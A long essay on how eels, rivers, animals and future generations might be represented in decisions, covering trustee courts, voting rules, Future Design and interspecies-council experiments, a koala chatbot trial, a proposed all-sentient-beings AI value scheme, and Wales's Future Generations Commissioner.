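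A dog that lowers its head and looks away resembles an ashamed person, so owners easily misread it. People are much less likely to make this mistake with an eel, because hardly anybody thinks they can read an eel's face. A biologist who wants to know where eels go therefore fits them with tracking tags. Familiarity gives an advocate more evidence, but it also makes her more likely to trust a guess without checking it.

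Beings more distant from us in time are not always more different from us in body. People living 10,000 years from now will almost certainly be more like us physically than an octopus in a tank today. The octopus has three hearts, and most of its nerve cells are outside its brain. Even its need for food has an exception, because in many species a mother octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. A keeper who judged her by human standards would think something had gone wrong.

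But the keeper can learn from his mistakes. He can watch other mothers do the same thing, or offer an octopus two dens and see which one it uses. People in the far future will share our need for clean water, but they can't show us what they prefer. So an advocate for the octopus starts with a worse guess about its needs than an advocate for future people does, but has far more chances to improve it.

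### What could each advocate at the dam defend?

The table gives examples of what the advocates at the dam hearing could reasonably say. A value here means something a being thinks is worth caring about, such as wild places or family loyalty.

| Being | Needs | Preferences | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eels | They need oxygen, and adults need a safe route to the sea to breed | They favour certain currents or types of bypass, if tests show it | None that anyone knows of |
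| River | It needs its spring flood to keep its present character | None | None of its own, though people value it |
| People in 2100 | They will need clean water and protection from a dam collapse | They will probably dislike power cuts, but nobody can say whether they will prefer a lake or a river | Most will probably care about their children, but they may disagree about wild rivers |
| People in 10,000 years | They will need clean water and protection from poisons, if their bodies are like ours | Almost nothing specific | Almost nothing specific |

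The biologist's claims about eels are among the easiest to check, even though eels are very different from us. She can put tagged eels through the company's proposed bypass and count how many reach the other end alive. Her main difficulty will probably be persuading the panel to care, and more evidence of eel deaths might not persuade them.

The river almost certainly has no preferences, so more evidence wouldn't show the ecologist what it prefers. Her difficulty has little to do with how different the river is from her. She would have the same difficulty with a rock in her garden, even after living beside it for years, because the rock has no preferences either.

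The official who speaks for the people of 2100 can rely mostly on engineers' estimates of how quickly the reservoir will fill with silt and how the dam will age. He needs to assume only that people will still drink water and can still drown in floods. He has much less support for claiming that they will miss the river, especially since the decision itself will help shape what they like.

He can also arrange for somebody to correct him later. The panel could require an inspection of the dam and a public review every ten years. People born in 2040 could then use the 2060 review to tell the company what the official had got wrong. They would be forty years closer to the people of 2100, and some of them would still be alive then.

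Someone speaking for people 10,000 years from now couldn't say much about the dam itself, which will probably have collapsed or silted up long before then, and would find it hard to show that the dam will affect whether those people have clean water. Her best arguments would be about things that last. If the reservoir would bury a dump of long-lived poison out of reach, she could object without knowing anything about the tastes of the people the poison might harm.

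She could also point out that if the dam helps to wipe out this species of eel, the species will still be extinct in 10,000 years. That is a much safer prediction than any about what people will think of eels by then, since they may blame us for the loss or may never have heard of eels.

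## What should happen when their needs conflict?

The advocates for the eels and for the people of 2100 might both prove all their claims about needs and still ask the panel for opposite things. The eels need an open river, and the people of 2100 may need a hospital that runs on the dam's electricity. The panel can't settle which need should come first by gathering more evidence about either one.

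In *Just preservation*, Treves, Santiago-Ávila and Lynn (2019) propose sending such conflicts to a court with constitutional powers, where advocates would argue for animals, young people and future generations of every species against those who want to use nature now. In their view, conservation has failed partly because it relies on agreement among interested parties, who can only be living people.

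These advocates would train as trustees of charitable assets. Trustees are used to serving people with conflicting wishes, such as a widow who wants to sell the family paintings and grandchildren who hope to inherit them, and the law forbids trustees to put their own interests first. The advocates would also have to learn ecology, ethics and how the animals they speak for perceive the world. Because their clients could never question them, Treves and colleagues would expect the advocates to respond to criticism from anyone else and to look for their own mistakes.

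The court could overrule a majority of voters, as constitutional courts already do to protect minorities. It would also distinguish essential human needs, such as hunting for food, from trivial ones.

This would give every party a hearing, but the judges would still need some basis for choosing between them. Treves and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed conflicts among the parties they want the court to hear. They say that a trustee for the future must argue for almost pure preservation. If the people of 2100 turn out to need the hospital, that trustee would be arguing against the needs of some of the people she represents.

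### Salmon and bears

Fisheries agencies often aim for the largest catch of salmon that people can take every year without running down the stock. Treves and colleagues think no court would uphold this goal if it gave fair consideration to the bears and seals that eat salmon. Palmer and Fischer (2019), in *Just policy paralysis?*, reply that a court that took individual animals seriously would have to consider the salmon too. They ask how one advocate could serve both the salmon and the bears.

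The advocate might say that her job covers only what people do to animals, not what bears do to salmon. This works for the fishing quota, because a trawler's catch harms both bears and salmon, but not for a proposal to reintroduce bears to a valley, which is a human decision that would help bears and harm salmon.

Palmer and Fischer give a larger example, a plan to cool the Earth by pumping sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. Many land animals would do better in a cooler world, but the oceans would become more acidic and many sea animals would do worse. The plan would also change which animals are born, so the puzzle about Nora and Sam also applies to bears and salmon. Palmer and Fischer fear that a process representing all these interests would never reach a decision, so they suggest including as many as possible without causing gridlock.

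That is partly reasonable, but somebody has to choose whom to leave out. The easiest animals to leave out will be those whose needs conflict with what people want, and they most need an advocate.

Giving salmon and bears separate advocates would at least prevent one person from quietly sacrificing the salmon. Lawyers follow a similar rule. If two sisters in a custody dispute want opposite things, the same lawyer normally can't keep representing both.

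### Killing rats to save birds

Sealing and whaling ships accidentally brought rats to South Georgia, a British island in the South Atlantic. The rats ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds and of the South Georgia pipit, a songbird that lives nowhere else. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopter crews dropped poisoned bait across the island, and a survey in 2018 found no rats left. The poison stops blood from clotting, so a rat that eats it may take several days to die of internal bleeding.

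Someone speaking for the island's ecosystem or for the pipit as a species would have supported the poisoning, while someone speaking for individual rats would have opposed it. Treves and colleagues say that conservation is confused about what people owe individual animals. Tiffin (2019), in *Human interests*, answers that this is an outright conflict and that clearer thinking won't remove it.

*Granting political representation to non-humans* (Gray, 2019) favours representing populations in most cases, because nobody can argue separately for every beetle. This is practical, but it almost decides the South Georgia case in the pipits' favour in advance. The pipits could have died out, whereas losing one island would barely affect brown rats as a species. The suffering of the rats that ate the bait would scarcely be considered.

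An ecosystem like South Georgia's probably has no interests of its own, so the case for poisoning the rats has to rest on the interests of animals. The rats would have gone on eating live chicks every year, and the suffering of many generations of chicks seems to outweigh that of one generation of rats. An advocate for the rats would still have been useful, because she could have pressed for a quicker poison even if she lost the argument over whether to poison them, as she probably would have.

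### The toad and the road

A conflict in Ecuador is harder, because people stand to lose something important. The Jambato harlequin toad is a small black animal with an orange belly. Scientists thought it was extinct until 2016, when a child found a surviving population near the town of Angamarca in the Andes. The town was thrilled at first, according to Brookshire (2026), in *What does it mean to give nature rights?*

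About 7,000 people live in the river basin. National Geographic's *This Toad Is Fighting for Survival—and It Has a Lawyer* (2026) reports that their road is too narrow for heavy trucks or for getting patients to the nearest city quickly at night. The provincial government began building a better road through the valley where the toads live.

Ecuador's constitution has given rights to nature since 2008 and lets anyone call on the authorities to enforce them. The lawyer Gustavo Redín, who works for a coalition of environmental groups, brought a case for the toad. On 4 January 2026 a local court stopped work on the road. According to Inside Climate News' *In Ecuador's Battle of Toad vs. Road, Toad Wins*, the court required the government to prove that the road wouldn't make the toad extinct. The court lifted its order a few days later, after the province produced an environmental licence. Campaigners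 then challenged the licence in a court in Riobamba, which ruled for the toad on 7 March.

The Riobamba court accepted that the toad could sue and held that wild animals deserve protection for their own sake. But it ruled for the toad because officials hadn't followed the proper procedure, and it didn't weigh the toad's survival against the residents' need for a road. As Verfassungsblog's *Jambato, the Harlequin Toad, the Plaintiff* (2026) explains, the judge found that the environment ministry had relied on inaccurate information from the province and failed to check it, even after the campaigners complained.

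Judges heard an appeal on 24 June, according to La Gaceta's *Evidencia científica respaldaría la protección judicial del hábitat de la última población* (2026). In late October the March ruling was still holding up the roadwork. El Heraldo's *Piden reanudar trabajos carretera Ambato-El Corazón* (2026) describes villagers and Indigenous leaders marching through the city of Ambato to ask for the work to resume.

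It helps to ask what each side could accept instead. Treves and colleagues' distinction between essential and trivial needs doesn't help here, because getting a sick child to hospital is clearly essential. The residents need a safe way out of the valley, and this road is one way to provide it. In their petition, *Detener la ampliación de la carretera que afecta al hábitat del Jambato*, the campaigners ask for a road compatible with conservation. In June the two provinces involved decided to open another route to Angamarca while the case continued, according to La Gaceta's *La vía Angamarca–Cilipo–Ambato será entregada el 2 de julio* (2026). If an ambulance can use that route at night, the conflict is much less severe.

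The toads have fewer alternatives. Lourdes Tibán, who heads the provincial government, suggested that villagers collect the toads and move them, but the environment ministry rejected this as ecologically unfeasible. The toads also face drought, fires, high temperatures and invasive species, so stopping the road may not save them. If the country wants to keep the toad, it seems fair that the country should pay for the residents' other road, since some of its poorer citizens would otherwise bear most of the cost.

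Brookshire compares the case with an American one. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress then exempted the dam from the law, and the builders finished it in 1979. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they did so well that the government took the species off the endangered list in 2022. So Tibán's idea was not absurd in principle, though a toad that depends on one valley may be much harder to move. The American case also shows that a court victory may not protect an animal for long if the legislature disagrees.

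### When future people outnumber the living

Treves and colleagues point out that future generations vastly outnumber living adults but have no power in elections. Giving every future person a vote would create the opposite problem. If people go on having about 130 million babies a year, 1.3 trillion people will be born in the next 10,000 years, or about 160 for everyone alive today. The living would lose every vote in which the two groups disagreed. For example, future people could vote against building a hospital for the living because each of them would be very slightly richer without it.

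A living person would have to cast those votes. The planning official would have 1.3 trillion votes at the dam hearing, and no voters could dismiss him. An advocate for the world's roughly 20 quadrillion ants could outvote him.

So counting individuals is a poor rule, but the other rules have problems too. The table shows the result of applying each of five possible rules to the three conflicts.

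| Rule | Rats and birds | Toad and road | Living and future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Depends on how many future chicks count | Residents probably win, unless tadpoles vote | Future people always win |
| Votes weighted by what is at stake | Depends on how bad poisoning is compared with being eaten | Depends on how anyone compares illness with extinction | Small gains to trillions can still win |
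| Protected minimum | Fails, since either rats or chicks die | Works if another road is good enough | Works unless both groups' basic needs are at risk |
| Power to delay | Rats eat more chicks in the meantime | Allows time for checks, but patients wait | Helps if the harm is permanent and waiting is cheap |
| Separate advocates | Somebody argues for the rats | Both sides get a hearing | Exposes the conflict without settling it |

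Weighted votes look fairer than equal ones, but they can still let many small savings outweigh a few people's basic needs. Suppose the dam would save two million customers a pound a month each but leave 40 people in 2100 without safe water. Even if each of the 40 had 10,000 times the weight of a customer, they would have 400,000 votes against two million. A higher weight could reverse the result, but then whoever set it would be making the decision. Reserving a fixed share of votes for future people would stop them from outvoting the living, though it is hard to justify a fifth rather than a third.

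A protected minimum avoids this arithmetic. Under such a rule, nobody may deprive others of their basic needs to provide something less important, however many people would benefit. Nobody could take the water of 40 people to make electricity cheaper for the two million customers, or close a hospital today to make a trillion future people slightly richer. The rule works less well for wild animals. Most salmon die young whatever people do, so an animal's minimum can only be a limit on what people do to it.

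The rule also doesn't settle conflicts between two minimums. It then makes sense to look for another way to meet one of the needs, as the provinces did with their second route. If there isn't one, it seems better to accept a loss that somebody can later repair or compensate than one that nobody can. That would favour the toad over faster freight, but probably not over the lives of patients.

Delay gives people time to look for such alternatives. In 2009 Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed giving the delaying power to any third of an ordinary legislature, rather than to special representatives of future people. These legislators could also demand a referendum on a law if they believed it could seriously harm future people. Living voters would still make the final decision, but the proposal assumes that they may think differently after more time to consider the harm.

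The opposition alone often makes up a third of a legislature, so it could use the power to obstruct laws it dislikes for other reasons. Delay also keeps things as they are, which helps the eels because the river is open now, but would not have helped the pipits. Opponents of a law to close coal power stations could claim that it would leave future generations poorer, and keep the stations running for years. A delaying power is therefore safest when it applies only to acts that are hard to reverse, such as damming a river, and when somebody has to use the time to gather evidence.

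### Should a powerful AI follow animals' wishes?

All these rules rely on human advocates to say what the absent want or need. Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, considers giving that job to an AI. He starts from "coherent extrapolated volition", a 2004 proposal by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this proposal, a future AI far more intelligent than people would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

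Moret objects that animals would then matter only as much as these idealised humans cared about them. He compares this to an AI that followed only men's wishes. After enough thought, men might care about women as much as about themselves, but it would be unreasonable to ask women to rely on that. He thinks animals have even less reason for confidence, given how people treat them on farms. He also worries about enormous suffering, for example if people used such an AI to spread wildlife to other planets because they found it beautiful.

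His alternative would follow the wishes of all sentient beings, including any digital minds that could feel. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The AI includes every being that has more than a negligible chance of being sentient, such as a squirrel.
2. It builds a detailed model of the squirrel's mind, without changing the squirrel.
3. It improves the model so that it knows more and can reflect on its aims, and works out what it would then want.
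4. It does the same for everyone else, finds what all the improved models would agree on, and acts on that.
5. After each action, it adds any new beings that now exist and repeats the process.

The last step is Moret's answer to the problem of numbers. If the AI served everyone it expected to exist after its action, it could create vast numbers of digital minds that share one simple wish, grant it and ignore everyone else. Under Moret's rule, only the wishes of beings that already exist determine which new ones the AI creates. The AI would model these existing beings as knowing that newcomers will get a say, so the modelled beings would presumably be careful about whom they let in.

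But this means the people of 2100 would have no direct say about the dam until they were born. Moret thinks the AI would protect them well enough, because it would respond to their wishes as soon as they existed. That might work for suffering the AI could stop, but the AI couldn't bring back the eels if they were already gone.

The proposal plausibly assumes that every sentient being wants at least to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. It also assumes that a machine that can work out a human's idealised wishes can probably do the same for simpler minds. This is more doubtful, because a squirrel, unlike a person, can't say when a model of it is wrong. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's idealised wishes would be like. As with an eel's hypothetical approval, it is also unclear why they should count as the real animal's wishes.

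Moret points out that humans can't work out their own idealised wishes either. That is true, but a person could at least read the result and ask for the reasons. He also discusses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's objection that putting idealised values in charge would in effect replace humanity with something else. Moret replies that the AI would change only its models, so real people and animals would survive. This answers the fear of replacement well, but it doesn't show that the models represent the animals.

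Yudkowsky has warned that including animals might give the AI goals that people would hate. For example, wolves might want it to help them kill. Moret answers that the AI would also count the wishes of the victims, and that the wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. This answer is convincing about wolves, but because salmon greatly outnumber bears, the same reasoning might well lead the AI to stop bears from fishing and feed them something else. Some people would welcome that, but most conservationists who want bears to have an advocate probably don't have this in mind.

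Another objection is that most people would vote against the plan, so imposing it would be undemocratic. Moret replies that animals are affected too and so have a democratic claim. The all-affected principle supports taking their interests into account, but it gives much weaker support to installing an AI that most people oppose and might never be able to switch off.

Moret has doubts about the plan. An AI designed to value digital minds might create many of them without detecting that they were suffering. A programming error might make it pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted, and the more beings whose interests it included, the worse that would be. Campaigning for the plan could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than a version designed only for humans would. Moret concludes that it is unclear whether anyone should try it. Such a backlash is plausible, since the Jambato's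 defenders have already faced threats over a single road.

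## Does speaking as an absent being change what people decide?

Moret's AI would have to work out what every squirrel wants. Some towns, government departments and researchers have tried the much simpler method of asking people to speak as future residents, birds or rivers. At the dam hearing, for example, the chair could ask a panel member to spend the morning speaking as an eel.

This might make her care more about eels or teach her more about what they need, and either could easily happen without the other. If she came to care a great deal about eels but wrongly believed they could survive the company's bypass, she might fight hard for a bypass that killed them.

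### Bargaining with the next group

The best-known research comes from Future Design, a Japanese movement started by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, in which some participants act as people of the future. Saijo (2019) recalls proposing a "Ministry of the Future", whose members would negotiate with everyone else on behalf of later generations. He was shocked to learn that the Iroquois already looked at such decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

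Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested a small version of this idea with 210 students in Japan. They put the students into groups of three and arranged the groups in twelve chains. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share it:

- Under option A, the first group in a chain got 3,600 yen, but both of the next group's options shrank by 900 yen.
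- Under option B, the first group got 2,700 yen and the next group's options stayed the same.

Five groups in each chain made this choice in turn, and a sixth only received what the others left. Each group would get 2,700 yen if all of them chose B, but if all chose A, the payments would fall from 3,600 yen to nothing by the fifth group. Later groups couldn't reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish group would always choose A.

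In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card that made them an "imaginary future person". The researchers told this member to negotiate for the people in later groups instead of for themselves. All three members were paid from the same pot, so an imaginary future person who argued successfully for B usually lost money.

| | Without an imaginary future person | With one |
|---|---|---|
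| Groups choosing B | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Ordinary members who ended up favouring B | 21 of 75 (28%) | 36 of 67 (54%) |
| Average length of discussion | 3 min 31 s | 5 min 51 s |
| Groups choosing B when all three members were prosocial | 7 of 16 | 8 of 14 |
| Groups choosing B when fewer than three were | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 |

"Prosocial" here describes people whose questionnaire answers showed a preference for good and equal outcomes for everyone. The imaginary future person made little difference to groups made up entirely of prosocial people, but a large difference to other groups. That is encouraging, because an advocate is most useful among people who wouldn't otherwise have considered the absent.

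However, ten of the 33 imaginary future people whose final opinions the researchers could identify favoured A, the option that hurt the people they were supposed to speak for.

The difference between 28 and 60 per cent is large, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions weren't fully independent, and there were only twelve chains. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. Unlike people at the dam hearing, who can't see the people of 2100, the students could see the later players in the waiting room.

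The imaginary future person in the game also had nothing to interpret, since everybody knew that later groups would prefer more money. The game therefore shows that a speaker can persuade people to act on an interest they already understand, but it doesn't test whether somebody speaking as a resident of 2100 would know if that resident prefers a lake or a river.

### Can it work without a speaker?

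A speaker may not always be necessary. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) used a version of the game in which each person decides alone. People who took the perspective of later generations still made more sustainable choices, so the effect can't come entirely from persuasion by another player.

*When money is not enough* (Testori, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,260 people who had to share a limited resource. People were more likely to use it sustainably if they knew that a future generation would bear the consequences. Moderate payments for restraint didn't have this effect on their own, but combining payments with awareness worked best. Awareness doesn't explain Kamijo's earlier result, because all the students in that study knew that their choice would affect the next group, with or without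 an imaginary future person.

Another approach is to send people a message from the future. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to receive a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in the future, or one from their own child in the future. The paper predicted that describing both a good and a bad climate future would make the future feel more vivid and immediate. Even if it does, parents moved by such a letter may be no more willing to support a costly climate policy or give money.

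It is therefore important to check what each study measured. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) ran three studies with 8,775 people, including a role-play, and measured whether people extended moral concern to the distant future. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) describes a study that measured willingness to make sacrifices, which increased when people thought about future generations, but apparently not in men. If that is right, who sits on the dam panel could matter as much as the exercise.

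### Residents of 2060

Several Japanese towns have used Future Design for real decisions. In Yahaba, in the north of the country, one group of residents worked out policies as people of the future and another as their present selves. According to Atmos, an environmental magazine, the two groups met after months of discussion to debate subjects such as infrastructure and health care. *Future Design Applied in the Town of Yahaba in Iwate Prefecture* (Yoshioka, 2019) describes workshops on the town's water supply that included tours of purification plants and tasting sessions.

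Yahaba later set up a Future Strategy Office. FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainability, reports that people who take the perspective of residents of 2060 recommend significantly more transformative plans. In 2019, the city of Suita tried the method on its environmental plan in four workshops with residents and city officials. Hara, Naya and colleagues ran the workshops and describe them in *Changes in perception and the effects of personal attributes in decision-making* (2023).

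The newest trials are again about water, a sensible subject because old pipes will leak regardless of how people's values change. Hara, Ikenaga and Arai (2025), in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, tested the method with policymakers in one municipality, while Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues used it in a large survey of residents. In the survey, imagining the future perspective significantly changed what people thought about raising water rates, according to the University of Osaka's *Adopting the perspective of Imaginary Future Generations (IFGs)* (2025). This matters because a questionnaire can reach thousands of residents, and few towns could put that many through months of workshops.

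These trials bring the method closer to real politics, but they provide less evidence about whether the resulting plans are good for future people, since a more transformative plan isn't necessarily a better one. The people who speak as residents of 2060 also have to invent those residents, much as Allen Tough invented the senders of his letter. If they imagine a growing town and the population shrinks, they may leave the real residents with pipes that nobody needs.

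### From a ritual to a government consultation

The version for other species began as a ritual for environmental campaigners. In the 1980s the American Buddhist scholar Joanna Macy and the Australian rainforest activist John Seed developed the Council of All Beings. Participants spend time outdoors, choose an animal, plant or natural feature, and usually make a mask for it. They then sit in a circle and speak as that being, while a few take turns sitting in the middle as humans and listening. Macy and Seed wanted to change how people felt about the rest of nature, and weren't trying to advise officials.

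Phoebe Tickell, founder of the British organisation Moral Imaginations, worked with Macy to turn this into the Interspecies Council. Interspecies Council's *Bringing the voice of nature into decision-making* describes the method as combining role-play and research with the format of a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations.

The British government held its first interspecies council in April 2023, beside the River Roding in east London. The council was part of a project for the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs on how people might manage rivers after 2043. The 24 participants included civil servants and people with a professional or community interest in the area, according to *What's an interspecies council?*. They imagined what might concern other species, such as bees and reed warblers.

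Policy Lab's *Using experimental methods to reimagine decision-making for the freshwater system, post 2043* (2024), an account by the government team that ran the project, acknowledges that nobody can truly know the answers. It reports that the discussion exposed tensions and led people to think about compromises. Almost all the participants described a lasting change in how they saw nature, the world or themselves. But they described it just one week afterwards, too soon to show that it lasted, and people willing to spend a day speaking as a reed warbler probably already cared about rivers.

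Campaigners used the method in 2025, when Defra consulted the public about land use in England. In *More Than Human*, the food campaign group Foodrise objects that Defra's plans treated the living world as a service provider for people. Foodrise and two partners therefore brought together more than 35 people in London that April to write a response on behalf of other beings.

Claudia Fernandez de Cordoba Farini, a researcher who spoke as yellow rattle, a meadow flower, describes the day in Participedia's *A More-Than-Human Response to Defra’s Land Use Consultation for England*. About a week beforehand, each participant received a briefing on their being and was told to research its history, habitat and needs. They could bring an object or clothing to help them get into the role. On the day, each spoke in a circle and the others replied, "We hear you, being." After lunch they discussed Defra's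 questions in small groups, where their own opinions sometimes blurred with their beings'.

The participant who spoke as yellow rattle had learned from the briefing that fertiliser threatens the plant, as does mowing before it has dropped its seeds. A botanist could check both claims, and a farmer could act on them. She also proposed that Defra call its plan a "Land Care Framework", which may be a good idea, but it is hard to see how the name would benefit the plant. Other participants, speaking as a pig and a chicken, denied that domestic animals had consented to human control, a view people have defended for years without speaking as animals.

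Foodrise drafted the response from what people had said, and Defra received it along with 7,380 others. Foodrise says civil servants discussed it. But Defra's final plan, published in March 2026, kept the phrase "land use" and gave other species no representation in decisions. The plan mentions stewardship and longer-term thinking, which the council had also asked for, but with so many responses, nobody can tell whether the council influenced this. One participant seems to have expected little effect on policy, writing that they had met "to let our imaginations run literally wild".

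### A boat trip in Mechelen

The Belgian city of Mechelen went further and used the method to plan a redesign of the Inner Dyle, an arm of the river Dijle that runs for 2.5 kilometres through the old centre. In April and May 2024, about 35 residents spent three days discussing the plans with experts and each other.

After a first round of discussion, each resident took on the identity of a particular plant, bird or other animal and went on a boat trip along the river to get into the role, according to *Why local governments are tuning in to nature's voices in public consultations* (Van Ransbeeck, 2025). Van Ransbeeck runs a company that sells consultation software and is keen on such experiments. The European Urban Initiative (2024), an EU programme, says the city wanted to involve nature as a stakeholder.

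Stad Mechelen's *15 basisprincipes voor masterplan Binnendijle* sets out the 15 principles the residents agreed on and the city's plans for carrying them out. Several would help wildlife. The city intends to keep people out of some places during the breeding season and, because bats fly along the river, to experiment with lighting. But the principles also call for public toilets, drinking fountains and benches, so the residents were still thinking about human needs. The city also warns that it can replace few of the quay walls with green banks, partly because many are private or medieval.

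The city had promised only to consider the residents' advice, and its plans give that advice more practical effect than the London council had. It is much less clear that the boat trip made the difference, because the residents also listened to experts, and a panel that stayed in the meeting room might well have asked for cleaner water and more native plants too.

The city got more detailed knowledge from a separate study of the river, Stad Mechelen's *Biodiversiteitsstudie versterken van de biodiversiteit in en rondom de Binnendijle*, which examines water quality and selects the species the city should try to help. Someone who has spoken as a bat may be more willing to dim a street light, but the city still needs a survey to find out which lights bats fly past.

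### An assembly that spoke about animals

In 2025 the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) held a citizens' assembly. The organisers wrote to 15,600 households in England and Wales and added volunteers from a database when too few people replied. They chose members partly by their attitudes to animals, so that the assembly wouldn't consist only of animal lovers. The 44 members heard from 18 experts and met for about 25 hours. Role-play wasn't the main activity. According to Participedia, members did some exercises in imagining an animal's perspective, but nobody formally represented the animals.

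They still reached strong conclusions. Each of their 15 recommendations had at least 75 per cent support among members, and most had more than 90 per cent. They included higher welfare standards on farms and a ban on shooting animals for sport. In *Animal Futures*, the RSPCA responds to the proposed ban by suggesting consultations on a legal framework to deal with the harms of shooting. So on shooting, ordinary people who had mostly spoken as themselves went further than a charity that has campaigned for animals for two centuries.

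That counts against the idea that people must speak as animals to take animals seriously. But it isn't a fair test of role-play, because the RSPCA paid for the assembly and the agenda came from ideas that had proved popular in an earlier public consultation. Nobody has run both kinds of assembly on the same question with similar members.

On average, members rated their likelihood of changing their own behaviour at 6.9 out of 10. Some had already started eating fewer animal products, according to the RSPCA's *Citizens' Assembly urges UK Government to act on animal welfare pledges*. The evaluation also covered whether members felt heard and respected, but according to Participedia it didn't assess how well the assembly had represented the animals' interests.

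### Does it make people more accurate?

The Japanese experiments measured choices, the Roding council collected reports of changed feelings, and the RSPCA surveyed its members' experiences and intentions. None of them tested whether people who had spoken as an absent being, or deliberated about it, understood it better.

Research on humans gives some reason to doubt that imagining an absent being's point of view helps people understand it. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments in which they told people to imagine another person's point of view, then checked how well they guessed things like that person's emotions or a spouse's preferences. Imagining didn't consistently make the guesses more accurate, and it sometimes made people more confident. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy, but advocates for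 animals such as eels don't have that option.

Role-play might still help if it makes people look up facts they would otherwise ignore. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (Cooper, 2022) tried a disciplined version for an Australian town that was installing street lights that brighten when somebody walks past. Cooper used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe and want. Trees use the natural cycle of light and dark to time their growth, so a rational tree would presumably want darker nights.

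The method didn't work for air, because Cooper couldn't say what a particle of air would want. It was also unclear how to move from one tree to a forest, whose interests might differ. Cooper also admits that the tree's supposed view came entirely from published research and would inevitably reflect the designer's own outlook. The useful part was the research on how trees respond to light. The council could have read it without imagining that a tree wanted anything, though it might never have thought to look for it otherwise.

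A fairly simple experiment could test whether the role-play adds anything. Researchers could give two panels the same briefing on eels, ask one to speak as eels, and have a biologist mark both panels' answers to questions about what eels need. They could also ask how confident each panel is, since becoming surer without becoming more accurate would leave a panel worse off.

### A koala with an American accent

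A chatbot, rather than a person, can now play the absent being. Chatbots that speak as an animal are different from the models that look for patterns in real animal calls. Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, built one that spoke as a koala facing a bushfire. They interviewed specialists and used what they learned to write the instructions that set the koala's character, tone and knowledge. Fifteen researchers who study how people use technology then tried the chatbot in three groups.

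Before meeting the koala, each group chose another living thing and worked out how to bring its perspective into planning for a bushfire. Two groups chose a gum tree and one chose a platypus. They did this without any talking software, suggesting methods such as fire simulations, interviews with experts and cameras mounted on animals.

The koala's voice then distracted them. It was female and chatty, with an American accent, and several participants struggled to see the koala as more than an ordinary chatbot. They also described it as monotonous, like a lecture. Because it was always listening, people hesitated to talk to each other while it was speaking, so it dominated the discussion. Even so, some thought it was more of a teacher than an advocate, since it explained things but didn't challenge anyone. Others asked how one koala could speak for all the koalas and other species caught in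 a fire.

Tran and colleagues also showed the groups a three-dimensional koala through a headset. Seeing it cross a road made its situation easier to understand, but it barely moved, and one participant said it looked "like a statue". But participants also worried that a very lifelike talking koala would be unsettling, and one feared that such animals could turn into "Disney characters". Some preferred the idea of adding real footage, which would be harder to idealise.

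The participants thought that voice and realism affected how much authority the koala had, but Tran and colleagues didn't measure this. No participant rated how much they trusted different versions, and none of the fifteen took part as a planner making a real decision. Still, their reactions suggest a danger, because if an American accent can make accurate information about koalas less convincing, a better accent and more lifelike fur could presumably make wrong information more convincing.

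One participant asked how anybody would know whether the koala was correct. That would be hard to check at a real meeting, because the koala's claims come from specialists who aren't in the room and from a language model that may add things the specialists never said. A planner could at least ask a ranger how she knows something, and participants suggested that in some settings a ranger might be a better speaker than a koala.

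## What have official guardians and commissioners achieved?

A role-play ends after a day or a few weeks, and nobody then has a duty to keep speaking for the koala or the river. Some governments have created permanent offices to do this. These offices differ in who appoints the advocate, the advocate's mandate and powers, who can correct the advocate, and what decisions the office has changed.

The last point is the hardest to establish. If a government cancels a planned road after a commissioner complains, the complaint may have persuaded ministers, or the government may have run out of money.

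### Wales's commissioner for future generations

In 2015 Wales's parliament, the Senedd, passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act. It requires councils, health boards and other public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of later generations, and to work towards seven goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years. Sophie Howe was the first, and Derek Walker took over in 2023.

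The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act's first ten years, describes three types of Welsh commissioner. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can enforce legal standards. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, defends the rights of a particular group. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, who encourages and advises. Walker told the committee that this is the weakest of the three types.

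The commissioner's strongest power comes from section 20 of the Act, which allows him to investigate a public body. The body must give him evidence and respond to his recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. Howe used this power twice, once on how public bodies buy goods and services and once on the Welsh Government's own workings. She told the committee that the threat of a review alone had sometimes made a body act. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, said it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) names a new review, on Project Ynni, apparently the first under Walker.

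Reviews are expensive, and the office is small. Calvin Jones, a professor who gave evidence, pointed out that the office gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector costing almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000. An accounting problem prevents the commissioner from saving money in one year to pay for a review in the next. Ministers control both the appointment and the budget of someone who may need to investigate them. The committee wants the Senedd to take over both in time for the next commissioner. It also wants the government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court.

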